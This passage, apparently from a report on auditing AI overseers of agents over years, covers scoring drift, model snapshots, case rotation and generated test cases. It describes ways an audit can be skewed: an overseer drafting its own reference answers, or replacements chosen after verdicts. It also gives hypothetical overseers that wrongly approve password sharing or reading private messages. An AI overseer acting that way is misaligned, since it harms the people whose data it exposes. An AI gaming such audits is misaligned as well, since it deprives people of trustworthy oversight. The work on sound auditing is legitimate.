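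On essays from 2006–2007 that ETS used to test e-rater, the human and e-rater average scores were practically equal. On about 356,000 essays from October 2008 to June 2009, the human average was about 0.2 standard deviations below e-rater's. Yet the usual measure of agreement, the share of essays given exactly the same score by a person and e-rater, fell only from 59% to 57% on one of the two writing tasks.

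Trapani and colleagues listed three assumptions behind the comparison: that the test-takers' ability, the nature of their writing and the human standards had all stayed constant. They did not list a fourth, that e-rater itself had stayed the same, presumably because ETS controlled the program. The writing had changed. Essays on one task differed from the earlier ones in length, average word length and mechanics, and essays on the other differed in usage and average word length. These differences alone might have led a program that scores such features to give higher scores.

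ETS therefore had graders re-mark 3,000 of the 2006–2007 essays in 2009, without seeing the original scores. The new scores were 0.23 lower on average. (The chapter doesn't specify whether this is in points or standard deviations, but the two are close, since GRE writing scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9 in 2009.) The drop is about as large as the gap that had opened between people and e-rater, so stricter grading probably caused most of that gap. ETS ran a similar check over a shorter period in 2012 and found almost no drift. The same 1,308 essays averaged 3.53 in March and 3.56 in August.

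Auditors could use a snapshot in the same way to watch a human panel. If the panel and the snapshot disagree more on new cases than they did on old ones, either the panel's standards have moved or the new cases affect the snapshot differently. Giving today's panel some old cases helps show which explanation is right, as long as those cases haven't aged. The two-year-old essays had hardly had time to age, but old audit cases might have.

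### How METR re-ran earlier models

Organisations that measure AI ability already re-run stored models on new material. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports each model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, at which the model succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) announced Time Horizon 1.1, a revised suite of tasks. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228, and then ran earlier models on the result:

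| Model | Horizon on old suite | Horizon on new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The estimates are very uncertain even on the new suite, where the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes.

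The table shows why it was worth running GPT-4 again on the new suite. If METR had compared GPT-5's result on the new suite with GPT-4's old result, GPT-5's horizon would have looked 25 times as long (214 against 8.5 minutes). It is 59 times as long when both models are tested on the new suite, and 16 times as long when both are tested on the old one. Testing both models on the same suite avoids the error of mixing two suites, but the ratio can still depend heavily on the suite. METR thinks its new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Auditors who compare two overseers on new cases should therefore report what kinds of request the set contains, and ideally run both overseers on the old set too.

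METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Of the other 19, some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and some were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. METR tested two models on the new tasks just before their developer withdrew them.

In March 2026 the recent values moved again, this time without any change in models or tasks. METR fits this curve to each model's results:

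p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which p is 50%), and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) explains that the software had penalized large values of β, which made every curve too flat. The strongest models succeed on most of the tasks, so their curves reach 50% near the suite's longest tasks, and flattening a curve moves that point to a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected those of most older models less.

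Because the mistake was in the analysis, METR could correct it using attempts it had already recorded. This is another reason for auditors to keep every verdict, not only the approval rate.

In the March post, METR also reported that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the drop came from a group of five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at this kind of work. An overseer's apparent drift could also depend on a few cases, so auditors should check whether the drift still appears when they leave out one topic at a time.

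### Joining benchmarks through shared models

Sometimes nobody can run the old models on the new test, but many models have taken at least some tests in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses these overlaps. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind it:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. This is the formula for finding drifted cases in a human panel, with a slope added.

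Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 88% on the old benchmark and 27% on the new one. The model's capability is 20 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 30 points harder. If an early model scored 50% on the old benchmark and a recent model scores 50% on the new one, the recent model is 30 points more capable, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

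In practice, many models provide the overlap. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. As with panels and cases, adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch calculates all the other values together, so a model's score can shift slightly when Epoch adds results for other models, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains. Auditors who used such an index would have to date every published version.

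Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. If Claude models were the only ones tested on both the coding benchmark and the others, the coding benchmark would therefore look easier than it is.

METR and Epoch measure ability, so a higher score is better, which isn't true of an approval rate. An index of overseers built with the same formula would give each overseer a leniency score and each set of cases a difficulty score. Two overseers could have the same leniency score even if one approved risky payments and refused harmless requests for data, while the other did the reverse. The methods show that old and new overseers can be placed on the same scale, but not which overseers' verdicts are sound.

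### When the stored judge changes without notice

A direct comparison works only if the snapshot is still the same model it was in 2024. Auditors who can reach it only through a developer's service may not be able to tell whether it has changed. The best-documented failure of this kind involves Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, which did well in the hate-speech experiment with new words.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, took about 100,000 short texts that other researchers had scored with Perspective before September 2020 and scored them with it again in February 2023. The texts were the same, but Perspective had changed, and the number it rated as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper reports a 49% drop, but these counts give 46%.) Only 232 texts moved from non-toxic to toxic.

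These updates also distorted HELM, a public comparison of language models that used Perspective to score their output. HELM had scored different models at different times and kept the results. It had been running for less than six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored output of all 37 models. The share of toxic text changed for only 13 models, but 24 changed rank, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

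Google had good reasons to retrain Perspective, because insults change and earlier versions had known biases. The newer scores may well be better, but researchers unknowingly mixed scores from different versions. Perspective's makers announced some updates in an online group but warned that scores might also change without notice.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Perspective will close at the end of 2026. It never let users choose a fixed version, and after it closes nobody will be able to recover or verify an old score. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that others can keep studying it, but nobody will be able to find out how it would have scored a post written in 2027.

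### Who keeps the weights

A snapshot can be run on new cases only if someone has kept its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. From then on, the promise also covers models with significant internal use, which could include an overseer that Anthropic uses only internally.

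Anthropic's commitment to preserve its models gives outside auditors no right of access to them. The company still withdraws older models from its service because the cost of offering models rises roughly in line with their number. It counts limits on research among the drawbacks of retiring models and leaves open the possibility of making past ones available again.

Anthropic has since made one exception, for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still chat with the model and that others can request access through the API, the interface for programs. Anthropic intends to grant these requests liberally but does not promise the same for every later model. According to the list *Anthropic models*, it has also retired Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the models METR re-ran in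 January, so an auditor would need special permission to repeat that test today.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi notes the objection that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights ends if the company does, and suggests that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights. A company that buys an overseer from a developer should settle future access to the overseer's snapshot in the contract, before it has any old verdicts to defend. The contract could require the developer to run the snapshot for named auditors on request, or to leave a copy with a third party. If the model's weights are public, the auditors can keep their own copy.

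Auditors may have only a short time to re-run a stored overseer before its model is retired. *Anthropic models* lists a minimum of 60 days' notice before retirement. In that time, auditors can have the stored overseer judge a large reserve of unused cases and save its verdicts. They can then draw on the reserve for years, comparing each new overseer with the stored one on cases the new overseer has never seen. The reserve will still age, and it can't include cases about things that don't exist yet.

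### What can go wrong with an intact snapshot

The same weights can behave differently with different software. When METR prepared its new task suite, it also changed the program that gives models their tools and instructions. On identical tasks, o3's estimated time horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Much of this may be noise, but o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old program. Auditors should store the instructions, temperature and surrounding software with the snapshot. Epoch AI could not fully explain why its scores differed from published ones, because publishers often don't report the prompt or temperature they used.

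Random variation also affects some cases more than others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If verdicts vary in the same way, auditors can save money by running every new case a few times and then repeating only those on which a snapshot's verdicts differ.

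A more serious limit is the snapshot's knowledge cutoff. Suppose an AI agent asks permission to pay an invoice through a payment service that opened in 2026. The overseer should approve, because the company can cancel any payment within 48 hours. The 2024 snapshot may suspect a scam and refuse, just as an overseer might mistake a new treatment guideline for a fabricated one.

A snapshot also keeps the mistakes it had when it was stored. If it wrongly allowed agents to share passwords in 2024, it will allow this in new cases too, and a better overseer will rightly disagree with it. Testing agencies face a related problem when they improve a scoring program. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* notes that, in simulations, such improvements can make results less comparable over time.

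People therefore have to review the cases on which the two overseers disagree, of which there are 32 in the example with 96 and 116 approvals. If the reviewers agree with the current overseer on 22 of them and with the snapshot on 10, the current overseer is probably more accurate, even though it approves more. The reviewers should also check some of the 168 cases on which the overseers agree, since developers may have trained the current overseer on the snapshot's mistakes. Even if a random sample of 30 contained no errors, there could still be up to about 16 shared errors among the 168.

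### Testing a snapshot on a new case

Before auditors use a snapshot as the reference for a new case, they need to know that it still runs as it did and that it understands the case. They can test both in five steps:

1. Run a control set. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that public rankings keep a fixed set of texts and score it again whenever they add a model. Auditors can do the same with 50 old cases whose verdicts are on file. If two runs of the unchanged snapshot normally disagree on 5% of cases, two or three differences are to be expected. Seven or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the auditors should stop and look for a change in the model or its settings.
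2. Ask about the facts. In a separate session, the auditors ask the snapshot about whatever the verdict depends on, such as "Can the company still cancel this payment?" They don't ask for a verdict, because the question might influence it.
3. Explain what is new. If the answer is wrong, they add a short fact sheet about the payment service and ask again. The current overseer must receive the same sheet.
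4. Reverse the deciding fact. In a second version of the case, payments are final at once. The auditors collect the snapshot's verdicts on both versions, with several runs of each.
5. Decide whether to keep the case before looking at the current overseer's verdict. Otherwise they may be tempted to drop the cases that show drift.

The answers and the verdicts together show what to do with the case:

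| Snapshot's answer about the deciding fact | Verdict when that fact is reversed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Changes | Keep the case |
| Right | Stays the same | Keep the case, and have people review the verdict |
| Wrong | Changes | Reword the question and test again |
| Wrong | Stays the same | Leave the case out of the comparison |

A case is worth keeping even when the snapshot approves both versions, provided the snapshot correctly identifies the payment as final. Its approval is then a lenient verdict rather than a misunderstanding, and the test is meant to exclude only misunderstandings. Leaving such cases out would remove the snapshot's errors from the record and make the old overseer look better than it was.

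If 30 of the 200 new cases fail, the auditors can compare the overseers on the other 170 and have people review the current overseer's verdicts on the 30. They should publish both results. The failed cases will mostly involve the newest tools, which nobody has much experience with and where overseers may be most likely to make mistakes, so the results from the 170 alone could be too favourable.

The share of failures will probably grow each year. Eventually the auditors will need a newer reference, such as a 2027 snapshot to judge the cases of 2030. They can then add the change from 2024 to 2027 to the change from 2027 to 2030, but they must again assume, as in a bridge study, that both sets of cases would have shown the same changes.

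## Keeping an audit set in use for years

Bridge studies and stored snapshots help only if someone keeps writing, checking and replacing cases. Developers of AI safety benchmarks seem to do this rarely. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them between November 2025 and January 2026. One regularly updated his benchmark, while the other four had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to.

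The developers mentioned the time and money that updates take. One had meant to maintain his benchmark, but after putting it online and presenting it at a conference, he never found out whether anyone used it, so he had little reason to keep updating it. Another, who works on mental health, would have needed new data that were hard to get.

The developer who did update his benchmark believes that a prompt is valid only until he shows it to someone, because models soon learn to handle it. He therefore estimates an expiration date for each dataset he publishes and treats replacing it as a routine part of the work. Auditors could set such dates for individual cases. A case that depends on this year's price of a medicine might get one year, and a case with invented facts might get ten. Because these dates are guesses, auditors should review an expired case rather than remove it automatically.

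Five interviews can't show how common neglect is, though they are better evidence about the reasons for it. Even in a random sample, one developer out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 72%, and this sample wasn't random, because Li and colleagues found participants through professional contacts and social media. They also note that people in interviews like to appear competent, which would tend to make maintenance look more common than it is.

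Some of those reasons apply less to an audit. A company that audits its own overseer knows that the audit set is in use, though it still has to pay for new cases. The interviewees from industry described internal tests that change constantly as user logs and complaints come in. Such tests stay relevant, but a company can compare this year's results with last year's only if it planned the changes to allow that.

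### When to retire a case

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, list seven reasons to stop using a benchmark or part of one. They wrote the list for tests that compare models, and it fits an audit set unevenly:

| Reason | Example in an audit set | Does it suit an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Training data contain the stored verdicts | Yes |
| Annotation errors | Reviewers recorded a wrong reference answer | Yes, if nobody can correct the answer |
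| Semantic drift | Judges no longer know what a fax tray is | Yes, if rewording fails |
| Invalidated assumptions | The case assumes that a person reads every log, and nobody does any more | Yes |
| Task obsolescence | Agents no longer handle faxes | Partly |
| Statistical bias | Nearly every case calls for approval | Yes, but for the whole set |
| Saturation | Every overseer gives the reference answer | Rarely |

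An audit case that every overseer has judged correctly for five years can still be used to detect the first one that gets it wrong, whereas a benchmark for ranking models stops being useful once they all score near 100%. Auditors should therefore keep some of these cases, especially on serious matters such as secretly reading employees' messages. They also need some close cases. If an overseer suddenly agrees with every reference answer, auditors should check whether it has already seen the cases before concluding that it has improved.

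Task obsolescence is only partly a reason to remove a case from an audit set, because an old task can still test a principle that matters. The fax case is about reading other people's papers, and it can stay as long as judges understand it.

San Joaquin and colleagues set no thresholds and compare their list to case law, which develops through precedent. They also allow for retiring only part of a benchmark. In one check they cite, 57% of the analysed virology questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, contained errors, compared with 6.49% of questions across the whole benchmark. When errors are concentrated in one topic like this, auditors could drop that topic, give the remaining set a new version number and recalculate earlier results without it.

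Under their proposal, whoever retires a benchmark should publish a report with the reasons, the affected version, a timetable and advice on how to read past results. Developers should be able to appeal, and independent experts should sit on the review board. These formalities are needed partly because AI companies have little incentive to retire a benchmark that makes their models look good. A company whose overseer looks steady on an old audit set likewise has little incentive to retire that set.

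### Official guidance and AILuminate

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2). NIST describes the practices in it as preliminary. The guide's three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and none is about renewing a benchmark over the years.

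*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the draft with more detailed advice. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies whose members include the United States, the European Union and Japan. The paper recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination. Evaluators who compare results over time should use the same scoring criteria and graders throughout. When they adjust a test, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

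Auditors can adopt most of this guidance, but it doesn't cover how to build new tests or how to measure a model's tendency to behave in a certain way, and measuring tendencies is close to what an audit does. The advice to keep the same graders is harder to follow, because human panels change and an AI grader that never changes becomes outdated.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has the most developed plan for renewal. It tests whether chatbots respond safely to prompts in 12 hazard categories. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, version 1.1 has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. These correspond to the practice set and sealed set described earlier, but are much larger.

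In April 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced a system for replacing these prompts. Staff will retire a prompt when measurements show that it no longer distinguishes between AI systems or that it duplicates other prompts. After each change, they will recalculate how well the set covers the 12 categories and commission new prompts to fill any gaps. Each prompt will have a record of who wrote it, when and how they wrote it, and why it was included. When the AI scoring of a response is uncertain, qualified people will decide.

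MLCommons reports that BenchRisk, an independent scheme for rating benchmarks, gave AILuminate 75 out of 100 for longevity, while the median score across 26 benchmarks was 5. The rating can't reflect how well the new system works, because MLCommons is still building its first parts in 2026. Auditors should copy the records and the coverage checks. But the rule for removing prompts that no longer distinguish between systems is another saturation test, and it would remove the cases on which overseers have stayed steady.

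### Rotating five blocks of cases

In a simple rotation, auditors divide the 200 cases at random into five blocks of 40 and replace the oldest block each year. Two audits t years apart then share 200 − 40t cases, or a fraction 1 − t/5 of the set, and audits five or more years apart share none.

The main alternative is a permanent core of, say, 160 cases, plus 40 unused cases each year from a sealed reserve. Over the first five audits both plans use 360 cases, so they cost about the same to write. They differ in how precisely auditors can compare two audits. The margins below are for the change in the approval rate on shared cases, with 95% confidence. They assume that a fifth of the verdicts differ between any two audits, about equally in both directions:

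| Years between audits | Shared cases with rotation | Margin | Shared cases with a core | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 7 points | 160 | 7 points |
| 2 | 120 | 8 points | 160 | 7 points |
| 3 | 80 | 10 points | 160 | 7 points |
| 4 | 40 | 14 points | 160 | 7 points |
| 5 | 0 | No direct comparison | 160 | 7 points |

With rotation, auditors can measure change over five years by adding up the yearly changes, each measured on 160 shared cases. If the flips are random noise, the margin of error for the total is about 10 points. The sum is correct only if results on the retired cases would have kept changing the way results on their replacements did, which a bridge study must also assume. Auditors who can run an old snapshot on every new block avoid most of these problems.

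In return, fewer cases drift while in use. If cases drifted at roughly the rate seen in the US military test, where 25 of 200 items drifted in 16 years, about 13 of the 160 core cases would have drifted after ten years, but only about 3 of the 200 rotating cases at any one time. If 5% of the sound cases drifted every year, the figures would be 64 and 19. Rotation also limits the damage from a leak that nobody notices. Five years after a full audit leaks, none of its cases are still in use, whereas 160 of them would be if the set had a core.

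The core makes exposure easier to detect, because auditors can compare results on it with results on a sealed reserve drawn at random from the same pool. In a rotation, the newest block also has newer facts and wording, and perhaps newer authors, so a gap between its results and those of older blocks could have several causes. But a reserve from 2027 can't cover tools that first appear in 2030.

A compromise is to keep one block of 40 cases permanently and rotate the other four blocks. Any two audits then share at least 40 cases, but because the margin on those cases is 14 points, they would reveal only a large change over long periods. The permanent block should consist of cases with invented facts and plain wording, because these age slowly.

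MLCommons argues for retiring prompts based on measured performance rather than on a fixed schedule. For an audit, a fixed schedule seems safer because nobody can choose to drop the awkward cases. Auditors still need an exception for cases that leak or stop making sense before their scheduled retirement.

### Generating cases from a fixed description

Writing 40 sound cases a year is slow, but AI models can now do much of the work. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic for this purpose. A researcher specifies a behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios and measures how often and how severely a model shows it. For an audit, the behaviour might be approving requests to read private material that the task doesn't require. Each year, Bloom can use the same description to generate scenarios with new people, documents and settings.

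Results on generated cases measure how well an overseer handles a type of case, rather than one particular list. In a statistical report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An auditor usually cares about accuracy on the wider population, but estimates of it are less certain because they also depend on which cases the generator happened to produce.

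Gupta and colleagues report that Bloom's results correlate strongly with their hand-labelled judgments, and that Bloom reliably separates ordinary models from intentionally misaligned ones. These are sensible checks that Bloom measures the intended behaviour, but they don't show that two batches generated a year apart are equally difficult. A badly misaligned model would stand out in either an easy or a hard batch, whereas detecting a shift of a few points requires batches of matching difficulty.

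Auditors can check this by running the same snapshot on both batches. With 200 independent cases in each batch, the margin of error for the difference is about 10 points. With 1,000 it falls to about 4.

Generated cases are often variations on a few ideas, however, and then a large batch contains less information than its size suggests. If each idea yields m cases whose verdicts have a correlation of ρ, then n cases are worth only

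n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Suppose a generator produces 20 versions of each of 50 stories, and ρ is 0.3. The 1,000 cases are then worth about 149, and the margin is 11 points, slightly worse than with 200 unrelated cases. More stories would help far more than more versions of each.

As with a rewritten case, matching approval rates are not enough, so people should also check the deciding facts in a random sample from each batch.

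The generator is a model with a knowledge cutoff. If auditors freeze it, its cases will slowly become dated, and in ten years it may still be writing about the office software of 2025. If they replace it, the new one may write harder or more detailed cases from the same description. They can handle the change with a small bridge study, in which each generator writes a batch in the same year and the same overseers judge both batches.

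Generating cases also makes it harder to decide what to publish. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design, so that outsiders can judge whether it measures what it is meant to. They cite the SAT, an American college admissions test, whose makers guard the questions but publish the specifications and validation studies. The instructions given to a generator are part of the design, but anyone who has them can also produce thousands of practice cases and train an overseer on them. Auditors could publish what the cases cover and how people checked them, but withhold the exact instructions.

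### Who controls the changes

Suppose the auditors let the current overseer draft the reference answers for each new block, because it is fast and usually right. It wrongly approves 20 of the 200 requests, and in the original blocks the reference answers expose these mistakes. In a new block, the overseer's verdict is the reference answer, so a mistake counts as correct. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the blocks, the audit reports this:

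| Blocks replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the audit finds | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The overseer's score rises from 90% to 100% in five years, although its judgment hasn't changed. Even if people review the drafts and correct half of the wrong answers, the audit finds only 10 of the 20 mistakes after five years.

The same thing can happen when people write the answers themselves, if years of working with the overseer have led them to adopt its views. The effect on which cases they choose is harder to spot. People who no longer see anything questionable in an agent reading private messages may stop writing cases about it. The audit would then miss the problem even if every reference answer were right.

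The obvious safeguard is to use independent authors, who neither build the overseer nor depend on it in their work. They should record their answers before they see its verdicts. Truong and colleagues warn of a conflict of interest when one company both writes a benchmark and runs the tests, often while selling access or advice to the companies it tests. A neutral host can remove part of that conflict. NIST is setting one up for AI models in general, where developers can volunteer a model for testing on data they haven't seen. Its first three tasks concern image analysis, so it can't yet be used to audit an overseer.

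Authors who are independent of the company still share influences with everyone else. They read the same AI-written advice, and some will use an AI assistant to draft cases even if the auditors ask them not to. To catch missing topics, auditors can compare each new block with the original description of what the set should cover, and they can take some cases from complaints and incidents outside the company.

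If auditors record a reason for every change, as MLCommons plans to do for its prompts, outsiders can question individual decisions. But the decisions can still be biased as a group even if each one looks reasonable. Suppose refusal is the reference answer for half of the 200 cases in a set, and for 30 of the 40 cases that auditors retire in a year. The log may give a plausible reason for each retirement, but choosing cases at random would produce such a lopsided list less than once in a thousand times. Someone therefore has to read the whole log and count what left the set and what came in.

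Whether auditors decide to replace a case before or after seeing the overseers' verdicts matters as much as their reason for replacing it. Suppose the snapshot and the current overseer disagree on 28 of the 200 cases, or 14%. If the auditors review only those 28, find fault with each and replace them with new cases of the same kind, the overseers will disagree on about 4 of the replacements. The reported disagreement will fall to about 2%, though neither overseer has changed. If the auditors instead replace 28 cases on which the overseers agree, because those cases no longer distinguish between them, the reported disagreement will rise to about 16%, again with no change in either overseer.

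Auditors should therefore decide which cases to replace before they see the year's verdicts. People who saw last year's results, or who use the overseer every day, can still guess which cases it will get wrong, which weakens this rule. The rule also can't cover cases whose faults are found only after the audit. For those, a reviewer who hasn't seen the verdicts can decide whether the fault is real, and the auditors can publish the result with and without the affected cases.

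Finally, auditors should keep every retired case, with its reference answer and all the verdicts on it. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend planning this archive when the benchmark is created, and allowing researchers and investigators to use it. An archive lets auditors reverse a bad decision, but only if someone reviews the archived cases, which keep aging.

The archive also lets the auditors directly test the people who now write the reference answers. The auditors give them 40 retired cases without the stored answers and ask for a verdict on each. If they disagree with the old answers on 8, while earlier writers who judged the same cases twice disagreed with themselves on 2, the standard behind the new blocks has probably changed. The auditors then have to read the 8 cases to find out whether new facts explain the difference. If the facts are the same, the disagreement is about norms,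 and the auditors can't use the archive to decide which side is right.
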